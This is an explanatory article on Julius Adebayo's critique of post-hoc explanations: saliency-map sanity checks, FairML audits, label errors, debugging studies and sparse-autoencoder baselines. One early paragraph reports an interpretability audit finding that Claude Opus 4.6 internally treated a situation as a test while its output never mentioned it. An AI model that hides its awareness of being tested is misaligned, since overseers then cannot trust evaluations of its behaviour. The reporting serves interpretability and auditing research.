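# Julius Adebayo's critique of post-hoc explanations and his case for interpretable-by-design models

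## Who is Julius Adebayo, and what is the dispute about explaining models?

Julius Adebayo is a computer scientist who works on interpretability, the study of why machine-learning models produce the outputs they do. He is best known for a 2018 paper that tested popular methods for explaining image classifiers, and he now runs Guide Labs, a San Francisco company that trains language models to be explainable. Most interpretability researchers take a finished model and try to work out what it has learned. Adebayo disputes this approach, which he calls "reading tea leaves" in his essay *Interpretable Intelligence* (2024, revised March 2026). He thinks it is unreliable because ordinary training does nothing to keep a model's internals readable. He wants developers to train models so that explanations of them are true.

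A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic, and its weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that determine what the arithmetic does to an input. Training starts with random weights and uses gradients to adjust them until the outputs fit the training data. A gradient measures how much one quantity would change if you slightly changed each of the numbers it depends on. Training uses the gradient of the error with respect to the weights, but you can also take the gradient of the output with respect to the input. For a photo that the network labels "dog", this gives every pixel a number that measures how strongly a small change in the pixel's brightness would change the "dog" score.

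Those pixel numbers are a simple post-hoc explanation, an account of a model's behaviour that a separate method produces after training. They are also feature attributions, which score each part of an input by how much it mattered to the output. A saliency map displays these scores over the image. An explanation is faithful if it correctly describes what the model computes, whether or not it looks sensible. Most viewers will find a map that highlights the dog's face convincing, even if the network relied on the grass.

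Newer tools look at the network's internal activity. A sparse autoencoder is a second network, which researchers train on the activity of a finished model so that it rewrites a dense list of numbers as a few active features out of a very large stock. The hope is that each feature will match a concept: a topic or property that a person can recognise, tied to a variable inside the model. (The Golden Gate Bridge is a well-known example.)

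Adebayo has much the same complaint about all of these tools. A model with no constraints on its organisation can represent one concept in several ways, and a tool applied after training gives its users no way to tell which of them matters. But he grants that feature attributions can give insight to someone who uses them carefully and knows how the model was trained.

Plenty of people disagree with Adebayo, and they can now cite results from 2026. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic trained one module to describe a language model's internal state in text and another to rebuild the state from that text. They used the pair to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before its release and found signs that the model was treating a situation as a test, though its output never mentioned one. Their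 training objective does not explicitly reward faithful descriptions, which is the gap Adebayo worries about, so they checked the findings with independent methods. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, instead disputes the premise that ordinary training produces little readable structure. He reports that ordinary improvements in architecture, with no change in size or training data, raised the share of interpretable neurons in the last layer of an old image model from almost none to 99–100%. A companion study of language models, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* by Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), describes individual neurons as sparse, predictable and easy to describe concisely. If these findings hold widely, ordinary training produces far more readable structure than Adebayo allows.

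Adebayo came to this argument from fairness auditing. MIT News lists two master's degrees from MIT, in 2015 and 2016, and a doctorate in 2022. In between, according to his homepage, he was a research engineer at Fast Forward Labs, an applied machine-learning group, and a resident at Google Brain, where he worked on the 2018 paper. Hal Abelson, an MIT computer scientist, advised his doctoral thesis. *Towards Effective Tools for Debugging Machine Learning Models* (Adebayo, 2022) found that the post-hoc methods it tested could not identify mislabeled training examples and offered no direct way to fix a model's errors. He was then a postdoctoral researcher in 2022–23 at Prescient Design, part of the biotechnology company Genentech.

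Adebayo co-founded Guide Labs in 2023, according to the *Guide Labs* page of Y Combinator, the start-up accelerator that backed the company. His co-founder was Aya Abdelsalam Ismail, with whom he had written papers on building concepts into generative models. In November 2024 Guide Labs announced a $9.3 million seed round led by Initialized Capital, and it has since released a language model, Steerling-8B, to demonstrate the idea.

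### FairML

Adebayo's first tool was itself a post-hoc method. In his MIT master's thesis, *FairML*, Adebayo (2016) imagines an analyst at a US regulator who hears that a bank is refusing loans because of applicants' gender. The bank uses a million-parameter neural network to decide. Ideally the analyst would submit pairs of applications that differ only in gender and compare the decisions, but such experiments are costly and sometimes impossible. FairML is meant to approximate them by altering the model's input data.

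The obvious way to audit a model, changing one input and watching the output, can mislead when inputs are correlated. Adebayo's 2017 blog post for Fast Forward Labs, *FairML*, explains why, using a model that predicts income from age, occupation and education. Age and education are correlated, since few 16-year-olds have PhDs. If an auditor changes or deletes only the age column, the education column still carries a good deal of information about age, so the output may understate how much the model relies on age.

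The remedy, which Adebayo and Kagal (2016), in *Iterative Orthogonal Feature Projection for Diagnosing Bias in Black-Box Models*, set out with his supervisor Lalana Kagal, is to strip the age-related part out of every other column too. Treat each attribute as a column of numbers with one entry per person. If $x_1$ is the attribute under test, replace every other column $x_i$ with

$$x_i^* = x_i - \frac{x_1\cdot x_i}{x_1\cdot x_1}\,x_1 .$$

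Suppose three people are 10 years younger than average, average, and 10 years older, so the age column is (−10, 0, 10). Their schooling, also measured from the average, is (−4, 2, 2). The products in the formula are 60 and 200, and their ratio is 0.3, so in this sample each extra year of age goes with 0.3 more years of schooling. Subtracting 0.3 times the age column from the schooling column leaves (−1, 2, −1). This new column is perpendicular to age ("orthogonal" in the title), so no straight-line rule can recover age from it.

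The auditor runs the model on the altered data and gives the attribute a score of $|b - b_{\text{new}}|$, where $b$ is the model's accuracy (or mean squared error, if it predicts a quantity) on the original data and $b_{\text{new}}$ is the same measure on the altered data. Repeating this for each attribute gives a ranking. The software library that Fast Forward Labs presented in 2017 differs slightly, because it also perturbs the tested column and scores the change in the model's output rather than in its performance.

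Projection removes only linear relationships. To catch others, Adebayo adds logarithms, powers, sines and products of the inputs to the data, and averages the ranking with those of three standard methods for scoring inputs. He also tested whether FairML could rank inputs correctly by importance in made-up linear functions where he knew the right order. It mostly could until he added a lot of noise, and the projection method did about 15% better when it could query the function directly instead of learning an approximation of it from recorded inputs and outputs. But he drew the inputs independently, so he didn't test projection on correlated inputs, which it is designed to handle.

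For a real audit, Adebayo used records of 400,000 customers of a large European bank, along with the outputs of its models for credit limits and probability of default. Income ranked first in both combined rankings, and the two gender variables ranked last. He concluded that an analyst would clear the bank. Nobody had an independent answer to check the rankings against, so the audit shows how one would use FairML but gives less evidence about whether its rankings are right.

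Adebayo's 2017 audit concerned COMPAS, a proprietary score that courts in several US states use to judge whether a defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica had collected scores for about 7,000 people in Broward County, Florida, and found that black defendants who did not reoffend were almost twice as likely as white ones to be labelled high-risk. Adebayo had no access to COMPAS, so he fitted a simple statistical model, a logistic regression, to ProPublica's data and audited that. The number of prior offences scored 0.36, being African American 0.23, reoffending within two years 0.23 and being under 25 0.15. In ProPublica's own regression, race had ranked below age, past reoffending and being Native American.

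Fast Forward Labs attributes race's higher rank to how FairML handles correlated inputs, and says the audit strengthens ProPublica's claim of bias. Correlated inputs are probably only part of the reason, because the two rankings measure somewhat different things. A regression coefficient can be large for a very small group, whereas FairML's score depends on how far the outputs shift across the whole dataset, and "Native American" scored just 0.0005. Adebayo said that firm conclusions would need access to COMPAS itself, and that more complicated stand-ins for it gave consistent results.

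Adebayo's views have changed a lot since his thesis. In it, he wrote of an apparent trade-off between a model's accuracy and how easily people can interpret it, and hoped that tools like FairML would let companies deploy opaque models with confidence. By 2026 he was saying that Guide Labs had shown the trade-off to be false.

### Wrong labels and small groups

A fairness audit usually compares a model's outputs with recorded answers, or labels, which are often wrong. One check of 1,000 samples from a Google dataset of emotions in text found errors in 30% of the labels. In *Quantifying and Mitigating the Impact of Label Errors on Model Disparity Metrics*, Adebayo, Hall and colleagues (2023) examined how such errors affect the measures auditors use to compare groups.

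Their main measure was calibration. A model is well calibrated if, of the predictions it makes with 80% confidence, about 80% are correct. To measure miscalibration, they sorted predictions into ten bins by confidence, took the gap between average confidence and actual accuracy in each bin, and averaged the gaps, weighting each by the bin's share of the predictions. They did this separately for the largest and smallest groups in each dataset, defined by sex or race. They also tracked false positives, false negatives and error rates. The data covered income, employment, public health insurance, bank credit and toxic online comments.

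The researchers corrupted the data by flipping a percentage of the yes/no labels at random. In one set of tests, they kept the model fixed and flipped up to 30% of the test labels. The model's behaviour stayed the same, so any change in the score was an error in the audit. On the income task, flipping 10% of the labels changed the measured calibration error by at least 20%. In the other set, they flipped training labels, trained new models on the result and scored them on clean test data. Flipping 5% was enough to produce significant changes for minority groups. Across the study, the percentage change in calibration error was on average 1.5 times larger for the minority than for the majority, and the other measures also changed more for the minority.

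Random flipping hits every group's labels at the same rate but harms small groups more. Adebayo and colleagues conjecture that this is because small groups have fewer correct examples left. If a fifth of the labels are flipped, a group of 100,000 still has 80,000 correct ones, plenty to learn the pattern from, while a group of 200 has only 160. Training methods designed to tolerate bad labels did not remove the problem. On a modified image dataset with a 30% minority, these methods kept the majority's calibration steady until about a quarter of the labels were wrong, but the minority's calibration was sensitive even at low error rates.

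The second half of the paper tries to find the labels responsible. Retraining the model once for every training example would answer the question, but at absurd cost. Influence functions, a tool from statistics that Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang adapted to machine learning in 2017, estimate the answer without retraining. Koh and Liang asked how a training example $z_i$ affects the model's loss (its error score) on a test case. Adebayo and colleagues put a group's disparity metric $\mathcal{GD}$ in its place:

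$$\mathcal{I}(z_i) = -\nabla_\theta \mathcal{GD}^{\top} H^{-1} \nabla_\theta \ell(z_i).$$

The last term is the gradient of the loss on $z_i$, the direction in which that example pulls the weights $\theta$. $H$ holds the second derivatives of the training loss, and its inverse converts the pull into an estimate of how far the weights would move. The gradient of the metric converts that movement into a change in the metric, such as calibration error for the smallest group. A variant used to find mistakes estimates what happens when only the example's label changes.

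To test it, they flipped 10–30% of the training labels, ranked the examples by influence and counted how many of the top 50 had been flipped. The influence rankings beat the alternatives by 10–40%. Ranking examples by how badly the model fits them did poorly, perhaps because modern models can memorise wrong labels and so fit them well. The team also tried to repair the labels automatically. With 20% of the training labels wrong, they flipped the labels of the most influential fifth of the examples and trained for one more pass over the data. Calibration improved for every group, and most for the smallest.

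The paper calls this improvement provable, which is too strong. Its proof shows only that relabelling lowers an upper bound on the calibration error. The error itself may not fall, so the case for the repair depends on the experiments.

Adebayo and colleagues acknowledge that random label flips may do more damage than the mistakes human annotators make. They also ran the influence calculations only on logistic regression, where $H$ is easy to compute, and they note that influence functions are hard to work with for modern deep networks.

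## Do saliency maps depend on the model they explain?

Unlike FairML, which needed only a model's inputs and outputs, saliency methods also use its weights. By 2018 researchers had proposed many such methods for image classifiers. Because nobody knows what the correct map for a photo looks like, they had no good way to choose between methods and often went by how convincing the maps were. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed a minimal test, which replaces the network with one that has learned nothing useful and draws the map again. If the map stays the same, it can't contain information about what the original network learned, and some popular methods failed this test.

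Write $S(x)$ for the score that a network gives a class, such as "dog", on an image $x$. The main methods in the study were these:

- The gradient map is just the gradient of the score with respect to each pixel, $\partial S/\partial x$.
- Gradient times input multiplies each pixel's gradient by the pixel's own value.
- Integrated Gradients starts from a blank image $\bar{x}$, usually black, and fades in the real one. It averages the gradients along the way and multiplies each pixel's average by $x-\bar{x}$.
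- Guided Backpropagation computes the gradient backwards through the network but sets negative values to zero at every ReLU, a common unit that passes on positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero.
- GradCAM uses the last convolutional layer, a stack of coarse grids that respond to different patterns. It weights each grid by its average gradient, adds the grids up and keeps the positive part.
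- Guided GradCAM multiplies the GradCAM map by the Guided Backpropagation map to get finer detail.

### The two tests

The first test randomizes the model's weights. Adebayo and colleagues took Inception v3, a classifier trained on ImageNet photos, and replaced its weights with random numbers in 17 stages, working from the output end to the input end. They redrew the maps after each stage. They also randomized one layer at a time while leaving the others intact, and repeated the tests on smaller networks trained on handwritten digits (MNIST) and pictures of clothing.

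In the second test, the team shuffled the training labels and trained a new network until it matched more than 95% of them. Such a network can only memorise, and it does no better than chance on new images. The team then compared its saliency maps with those of a network trained on the true labels. If someone assigned diagnoses to CT scans at random and the explanations stayed the same, those explanations would clearly have nothing to do with how scans relate to diagnoses.

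The researchers measured similarity with the Spearman rank correlation, which compares how the pixels rank in two maps. They computed it with both signed scores and absolute values. They also used the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares local patterns of brightness, and a correlation between histograms of gradients, which summarise the edges in each map. All of these measures were close to zero when the researchers compared a gradient map with random noise.

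Gradient maps and GradCAM passed because their maps changed when the team randomized the weights or shuffled the labels. GradCAM's pass is less clear, since by SSIM its maps stayed about as close to the originals as those of Guided Backpropagation, which failed. Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM maps showed no change no matter how much of the network the team randomized. For example, Guided Backpropagation produced virtually indistinguishable maps for a network trained to estimate children's ages from bone X-rays and a copy with completely random weights. Shuffling the labels changed the Guided Backpropagation maps somewhat, but they still highlighted plausible parts of the digit.

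The maps from gradient times input and Integrated Gradients still showed a recognizable bird after several stages of randomization, and the rank correlation of their absolute values stayed high. But randomization scrambled the signs, which distinguish pixels that raise the score from pixels that lower it. With signs included, the correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized.

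### Why the bird survives

Gradient times input can produce similar-looking maps for different networks. For example, suppose an image has four pixels with values (0, 5, 0, 5), and two networks have random gradients (0.3, 0.8, −0.6, −0.4) and (−0.7, 0.5, 0.2, 0.9). Gradient times input gives (0, 4, 0, −2) for the first network and (0, 2.5, 0, 4.5) for the second. If you plot the absolute values, both maps are dark at the first and third pixels and bright at the second and fourth, just like the image.

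The rank correlation between the absolute values of the two gradients is −0.6. Multiplying each gradient by the input raises it to 0.78, although the networks have nothing in common. If you keep the signs of the products, the correlation is −0.33. Four pixels are too few for the exact figures to mean much, but the same thing happens in real images, especially those with a lot of black in them.

Guided Backpropagation doesn't multiply by the input, so it needs another explanation. Adebayo and colleagues compared its maps with the output of an edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness without using a model or training data. The two kinds of picture look strikingly alike. A viewer who knows that the photo shows a bird, and sees the bird's outline light up, may well take the outline for the network's reason.

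Adebayo and colleagues also worked out why a convolutional network's saliency map can show edges even if the network has learned nothing. In a network that slides one 3×3 filter over the image, applies a ReLU at each position and adds up the results, the gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the nine ReLUs around it are on. Across a uniform patch of sky, the same ones are on everywhere, so the map is flat. At an edge the pattern changes and a line appears, even if the filter is random. They suggest that something similar may happen in deeper networks, but they don't prove it.

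They concluded that methods that fail these tests cannot help debug a model. Still, they described the paper as a step towards better evaluation rather than "a verdict on existing methods".

### Objections

The first reply was to an earlier workshop paper, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018), which had made the broader claim that random and trained networks give similar explanations. In a note about that paper, Sundararajan and Taly (2018) defended Integrated Gradients, which they had co-invented. They pointed out that nearly 80% of the pixels in a typical MNIST image are black. Integrated Gradients gives every black pixel a score of zero whatever the network does, and these shared zeros raise the rank correlation. When they left out the black pixels, the correlation fell to about 0.4, roughly what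 you get by multiplying the same digit by two random vectors. When they kept every pixel and restored the signs of the scores, it fell to zero.

The numbers that Integrated Gradients produces do depend on the model, and the final 2018 paper accounts for this by reporting correlations both with and without signs. The pictures are still a problem. Sundararajan and Taly recommended showing positive and negative scores separately, and agreed that the display of these maps needs more work. Adebayo and colleagues tried colouring the two signs differently, but the digit's shape was still clearly visible, so an analyst might accept a map from a network trained on random labels.

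Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, objected to the choice of images. An MNIST picture contains only a digit, so a good map of a trained network should highlight the digit, and a map of a random network might too. The two maps would then match even if the method were perfectly sensitive to the model.

Yona and Greenfeld built tasks in which a trained network has to ignore part of the picture. In one, they placed two photos side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. Guided Backpropagation and the plain gradient highlighted just the espresso for the trained network, but both photos for a random one. Yona and Greenfeld accept that nobody should debug a model with a method that ignores it, but they think the randomization test may be too weak to separate the methods people use.

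This refutes the claim that Guided Backpropagation is independent of the model, because a method that ignored the weights could not have picked out the espresso. But a doctor looking at one of the bone X-ray maps would still have no way to tell whether the network had been trained.

Later work also found that results vary with the type of data and the network. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues, 2021) reported that the conclusions about images do not carry over directly to text. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues, 2023) tested networks that locate objects in photos and found that the outcome depended more on the network than on the explanation method. On its visual scale of sensitivity, Guided Backpropagation scored 7 with one detector, EfficientDet-D0,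 and 1 with another, Faster R-CNN. Part of the reason is that Guided Backpropagation changes the gradient only at ReLUs, and EfficientDet-D0 has none, so the method gives the plain gradient. The scores cover only 15 detections, but this explanation doesn't depend on the sample.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2023), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found that another common test ranks the methods in nearly the opposite order. They blurred the regions marked most important in each map and measured how far the network's score fell. Guided Backpropagation did substantially better than the gradient, gradient times input or Integrated Gradients. So did several versions of Layer-wise Relevance Propagation (LRP), a method that some of the researchers had helped invent. LRP passes the output score back through the network layer by layer.

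They give two reasons for the mismatch. One is that the randomization test gives noisy maps good scores. SSIM is close to zero whenever two maps are unrelated, so a method that drew random dots would score very well. Gradients in deep ReLU networks look a lot like noise, which may be part of why they do well.

The other reason is that randomizing from the top down leaves much of the network's behaviour intact. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, no weights above them can make the output depend on it, and a faithful map should leave it dark both before and after randomization. Some networks also have skip connections, which copy activity past a layer. Randomizing that layer then barely changes the output, so a faithful map should barely change either.

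The second point is a good reason to distrust the intermediate stages, but it can't explain what happened to Guided Backpropagation when every weight was random. The noise problem is harder to answer. Binder and colleagues accept that explanations should respond to a model's weights, but recommend using the test only to decide whether randomization has an effect, not to rank the methods that pass.

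Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tried to repair the test instead. One version averages each map over 50 slightly noisy copies of the image before comparing, which removes some of the noise. The gap between the best and worst methods shrank only a little, from about 0.38 to 0.34 in SSIM on one network and from 0.50 to 0.46 on another. The other version randomizes the whole network and measures how much more disordered the map becomes:

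$$q = \frac{\xi(\hat{e}) - \xi(e)}{\xi(e)}.$$

Here $e$ is the original map, $\hat{e}$ is the map from the random network, and $\xi$ is the entropy of the map's scores, which is high when the scores are spread evenly over many values. Guided Backpropagation ranked above the plain gradient on this measure, reversing the 2018 order. But the repaired test also has problems, since purely random maps did not always rank last.

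The maps from all ten methods in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* changed at least somewhat, so Hedström and colleagues concluded that all ten pass if the check is treated as a yes/no test. That is a very low bar, because the 2018 paper never set a threshold for how much change is enough, and almost any change can count as a pass.

If a map looks the same after someone has randomized every weight, then for that network and image you can't use it to find out what the network learned. Passing the test shows much less, since random dots would pass too. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) therefore presents the test as a necessary condition that even the most naive method should meet. Passing the test doesn't establish whether a map would help anyone find a fault, which Adebayo later studied with human users.

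### From saliency maps to sparse autoencoders

Researchers began to use the randomization test routinely on new explanation methods. *Investigating and Simplifying Masking-based Saliency Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) reports that its method passes the test, as well as a second one that deletes the highlighted pixels and trains a new classifier on what is left. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies the randomization test to a newer type of image model. Some researchers also began to design methods to pass it. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) modifies gradient times input and LRP to use the gradients of every label's score instead of just one, and to set irrelevant pixels to zero. Designing a method to pass the test is risky, given what Binder and colleagues found about noise.

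Related checks have since appeared outside image classification, though not all of them descend from Adebayo's work. *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science* (2026) checks whether AI agents that analyse data reach different conclusions on real data and on noise. *Calibrated concept profiles* (2026) sets out nine checks to run before interpreting a model's neurons. Two of them, which the paper credits to other researchers, are comparisons with chance, and if either fails, nobody should interpret the results.

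The closest parallel for language models concerns sparse autoencoders (SAEs). An SAE has an encoder, which decides which features are active, and a decoder, which holds a direction for each feature and adds the active ones up to rebuild the model's internal state. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, asked whether trained SAEs beat partly random ones. They do not cite the 2018 paper, and they randomize the explanation tool where Adebayo randomized the model. (They do cite a 2025 study by Heap and colleagues that comes nearer to his test, in which SAEs found features in language models with random weights.)

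They first tested four types of SAE on artificial data, where they knew the true features. They made up 3,200 features, combined about 20 at a time into lists of 100 numbers, and trained the SAEs to recover them. When some features were much more common than others, as in real models, all four types reproduced about 71% of the variance in the data, but three of them found only 7–9% of the true features, almost all of them the most common ones. The fourth, called TopK, found 43%. So an SAE can reproduce its input fairly well using mostly wrong features.

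For real models there is no answer key. The team trained SAEs on two open language models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B, and compared them with three handicapped versions. One had a decoder frozen at random directions and another had a frozen random encoder. In the third, the "soft-frozen" version, each decoder direction could move but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. These are the results for one common type of SAE on a middle layer of Gemma:

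| Measure | Fully trained | Soft-frozen decoder | Frozen decoder | Frozen encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance reproduced | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| Identifying a topic from one feature | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| Editing one fact without disturbing others | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

The editing test replaces some of a word's features with those from another word. A good edit changes the country the model gives for Paris to Japan but leaves the language as French. Korznikov and colleagues also had one language model describe each feature and another use the description to predict which texts would activate it. The predictions were 90% accurate for the trained SAE and 88% for the soft-frozen one.

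Their claim that the baselines "match" trained SAEs overstates the result. The headline figures use the best baseline for each measure, and no single baseline matches trained SAEs on all of them. Trained SAEs did significantly better in all 30 comparisons of how much variance was reproduced, 21 of 30 on identifying topics and 20 of 30 on editing. With the frozen encoder, only about 30% of features scored above 0.7 for interpretability.

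The soft-frozen version is also less random than it sounds. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can still learn a lot, because it can have a cosine of 0.6 with some new, learned direction, whereas two random directions in a space as large as Gemma's typically have a cosine of around 0.02. When the team raised the minimum cosine to 0.95, the editing score fell only from 0.73 to 0.68 and the topic score from 0.66 to 0.64, so learned directions probably don't fully explain the scores.

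The result shows that good scores on these benchmarks are weak evidence that an SAE has found the model's own features. An SAE with tens of thousands of random directions will contain some that line up with almost any topic by chance. The editing test barely distinguishes trained SAEs from the baselines on the other two layers tested, where trained SAEs scored 0.51–0.53 and the baselines 0.48–0.52.

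Korznikov and colleagues defend testing SAE features one at a time because people label and steer them individually. A defender of SAEs could object that features carry meaning in groups, but Korznikov and colleagues found that the best baseline trailed by only 3–8% even when the topic test used five features at once. They call their work a critique of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not of SAEs themselves, and recommend that anyone proposing a new type of SAE train the three baselines alongside it and report the gap on each measure.

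## Can explanations show people what is wrong with a model, and if not, why?

To test whether explanations expose a model's faults, Adebayo planted faults in image classifiers, so that he knew what a good explanation should reveal. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) tested fifteen feature-attribution methods on four kinds of fault. A second study, in 2022, added other types of explanation and tested whether people can find a fault without being told to look for it. The two studies suggest that explanations can often confirm a suspected fault but seldom lead people to suspect one.

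Accuracy scores miss many of these faults, because test images usually come from the same source as the training images and have the same quirks. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) describes a pneumonia detector that relied on X-ray markers that differed between hospitals and correlated with how common pneumonia was at each one. This is a spurious correlation, a pattern that predicts the label in the training data but has no real connection with it. The model will score well on X-rays from the hospitals it was trained on, but worse on those from a new hospital.

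### Planted faults

The methods did best at revealing a spurious correlation. The team pasted every bird in the training set onto a sky and every dog onto a bamboo forest. The trained network then gave 97% of empty backgrounds the label of the matching animal, so it had learned to use the background. An ideal saliency map would therefore highlight only the background. Thirteen of the fifteen methods came reasonably close to this ideal, with a visual similarity (SSIM) of 0.44–0.70, where a random map would score about zero. A looser comparison, which adjusts the ideal to fit each method's own map of the empty background, gave 0.78–0.98 for all fifteen.

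Wrong labels were harder to detect. The researchers flipped 10% of the training labels, then compared maps of the same image from a network that had learned the wrong label for it and a network that had learned the right one. The maps' similarity was 0.73–0.99, so they barely revealed the mistake. Influence functions, which trace outputs back to training examples, looked more promising in a small trial, where someone using them would have had to check an average of 11% of the training set to find the mislabelled images.

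The other two faults were random weights and unfamiliar inputs. With random weights, several methods related to Guided Backpropagation failed much as it had in 2018. To test unfamiliar inputs, the team gave pictures of clothing to networks trained on something else. Gradient maps from a network trained only on handwritten digits looked much like those from a network trained on clothing (a visual similarity of 0.70), although the two ranked the pixels in unrelated orders.

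In the user study, 54 people, most with some experience of machine learning, acted as quality testers at a company that sells dog-breed classifiers. They saw photos, the model's predictions and saliency maps, and rated from 1 to 5 how ready the model was to be sold. They firmly rejected models with random training labels or a randomized top layer, but mainly because they could see that the predicted breeds were wrong, so they would probably have rejected these models without the maps too.

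The spurious model is a better test of the maps. It had learned to recognise beagles by a canyon and pugs by a highway, so it could name the right breed as long as the background matched. These are the average ratings:

| Maps shown | Sound model | Spurious model |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 3.88 | 2.35 |
| SmoothGrad (gradients averaged over noisy copies of the image) | 3.77 | 1.98 |
| Integrated Gradients | 2.81 | 3.05 |

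Adebayo and colleagues conclude that people failed to identify defective models using attributions. That conclusion seems too harsh for two of the three methods, since ratings with them fell by more than a point and a half. Nobody rated the models without maps, so the odd backgrounds alone may have put some people off. But that effect can't have been very strong, or the ratings with Integrated Gradients would have fallen too. Still, some participants recommended the spurious model even after seeing maps that highlighted the wrong part of the photo.

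### Faults nobody is looking for

The researchers in the 2020 study knew which fault they had planted and where it would show up, but an engineer who receives a finished model doesn't have that information. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) imagine an engineer who must decide whether to approve a model for diagnosing knee arthritis, unaware that it relies on a hospital's tag in the corner of the X-ray.

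Adebayo and his colleagues used hand X-rays labelled by bone age, knee X-rays labelled by severity of arthritis, and photos of ten dog breeds. They added a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background to the images of one class in each dataset. To check that a model had learned to rely on this signal, they added it to images from other classes. They counted the model as spurious if more than 85% of its predictions for these images switched to the class originally given the signal. A model counted as normal only if this figure stayed below 10% for every signal.

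The team tested three families of explanation:

- Feature attribution, with four of the methods from the earlier studies.
- Concept activation, using a method called TCAV. The user collects images that show a concept, such as a tag, and trains a simple classifier to separate them from other images by the network's internal activity. This gives a direction for the concept, and TCAV measures how much a class's score changes when the activity moves that way.
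- Training-point ranking, which uses influence functions to list the training images that most affected an output.

For saliency maps, they made three comparisons. These are the results for bone age, where "marked" means that the X-ray contains the planted signal:

| Similarity between maps | Tag, gradient | Tag, Guided Backprop. | Blur, gradient | Blur, Guided Backprop. |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious model and ideal map, marked X-ray (high is good) | 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.21 | 0.13 |
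| Spurious and normal model, unmarked X-ray (low is good) | 0.37 | 0.75 | 0.28 | 0.64 |
| Spurious and normal model, marked X-ray (low is good) | 0.51 | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.51 |

If the X-ray has a tag and the user knows to look for it, the maps highlight it. Guided Backpropagation, which did badly in 2018, is the best of the four methods at this. But it also tends to highlight the tag when the model ignores it, perhaps partly because a tag has sharp edges. The other methods have the same problem to a lesser degree. None of the methods reliably picks up the blur, even when the user knows about it.

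The middle row of the table represents a user who has only unmarked X-rays. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps give this user no warning. That is reasonable for Guided Backpropagation, but the gradient maps of the two models scored 0.37, which is weak similarity by the researchers' own rule of thumb, so those maps did differ. The measure doesn't show how much the maps of two normal models would differ, so neither the researchers nor a user can tell whether this difference means anything.

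TCAV detected the tag and the stripes when the user tested for them, and raised no false alarms, but it missed the blur. If the user tested only concepts a radiologist would think of, such as the wrist and finger joints, the spurious model looked normal. A method that proposes concepts by cutting images into segments isolated the tag in only 25% of cases. Training-point ranking has a similar weakness. It brings up tagged training images when given a tagged X-ray, but the user has to pick one and then notice what the results have in common.

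The team then ran a study with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before. They warned one group that the dog-breed classifier might rely on spurious signals and told the other group nothing. The median ratings, again from 1 to 5, were:

| Explanation | Normal model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Spurious model, no warning | Spurious model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
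| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only people who had both a warning and TCAV rejected the spurious model. Without a warning, people shown SmoothGrad or TCAV still rated the spurious model a point lower than the normal one, while those with no explanation rated both at 4. This effect is somewhat useful because an engineer who hesitates may investigate, but hesitating is far from finding the fault.

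Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that the explanations contain more information than these results suggest. They showed that the 2022 measures are hard to interpret with a toy example in which a perfect explanation and pure noise both scored about 0.99 on the comparisons between spurious and normal models. Then they trained 100 models with a planted signal and 100 without, on simple pictures of shapes, and used a classifier to predict from a single explanation which group its model belonged to. With maps from Integrated Gradients, the classifier was right 99–100% of the time on one dataset and 72–83% on the other. On the first dataset it was almost always right even on images from unaffected classes without the signal, where a person would see nothing odd about the map.

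So the maps do contain traces of faults that the user doesn't know about. But the classifier learned to detect them from 140 models that the researchers had already sorted into faulty and sound, and every faulty model had the same planted signal. An engineer who has one model and doesn't suspect a particular fault has no such examples to train a classifier on. Cardozo and colleagues accept that people often can't see these traces, and they want new tools to extract them.

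### What ordinary training leaves out

In his essay, Adebayo blames the models more than the explanation tools, because ordinary training rewards only correct predictions, not the structure that explanation methods assume. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail et al., 2026), a Guide Labs technical report that Adebayo co-wrote, turns this criticism into two conditions for a faithful explanation.

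The first is agreement: the explanation has to predict what will happen if someone changes the input or the model's internal state. If $\Delta\ell$ is the actual change in an output's score and $\hat{\Delta}\ell$ is the change that the explanation implies, then

$$|\Delta\ell - \hat{\Delta}\ell| \le \xi,$$

where $\xi$ is the error you are willing to tolerate. The other condition, validity, is that the model's training must have covered changes of this kind. Otherwise its response may only show how it handles strange inputs.

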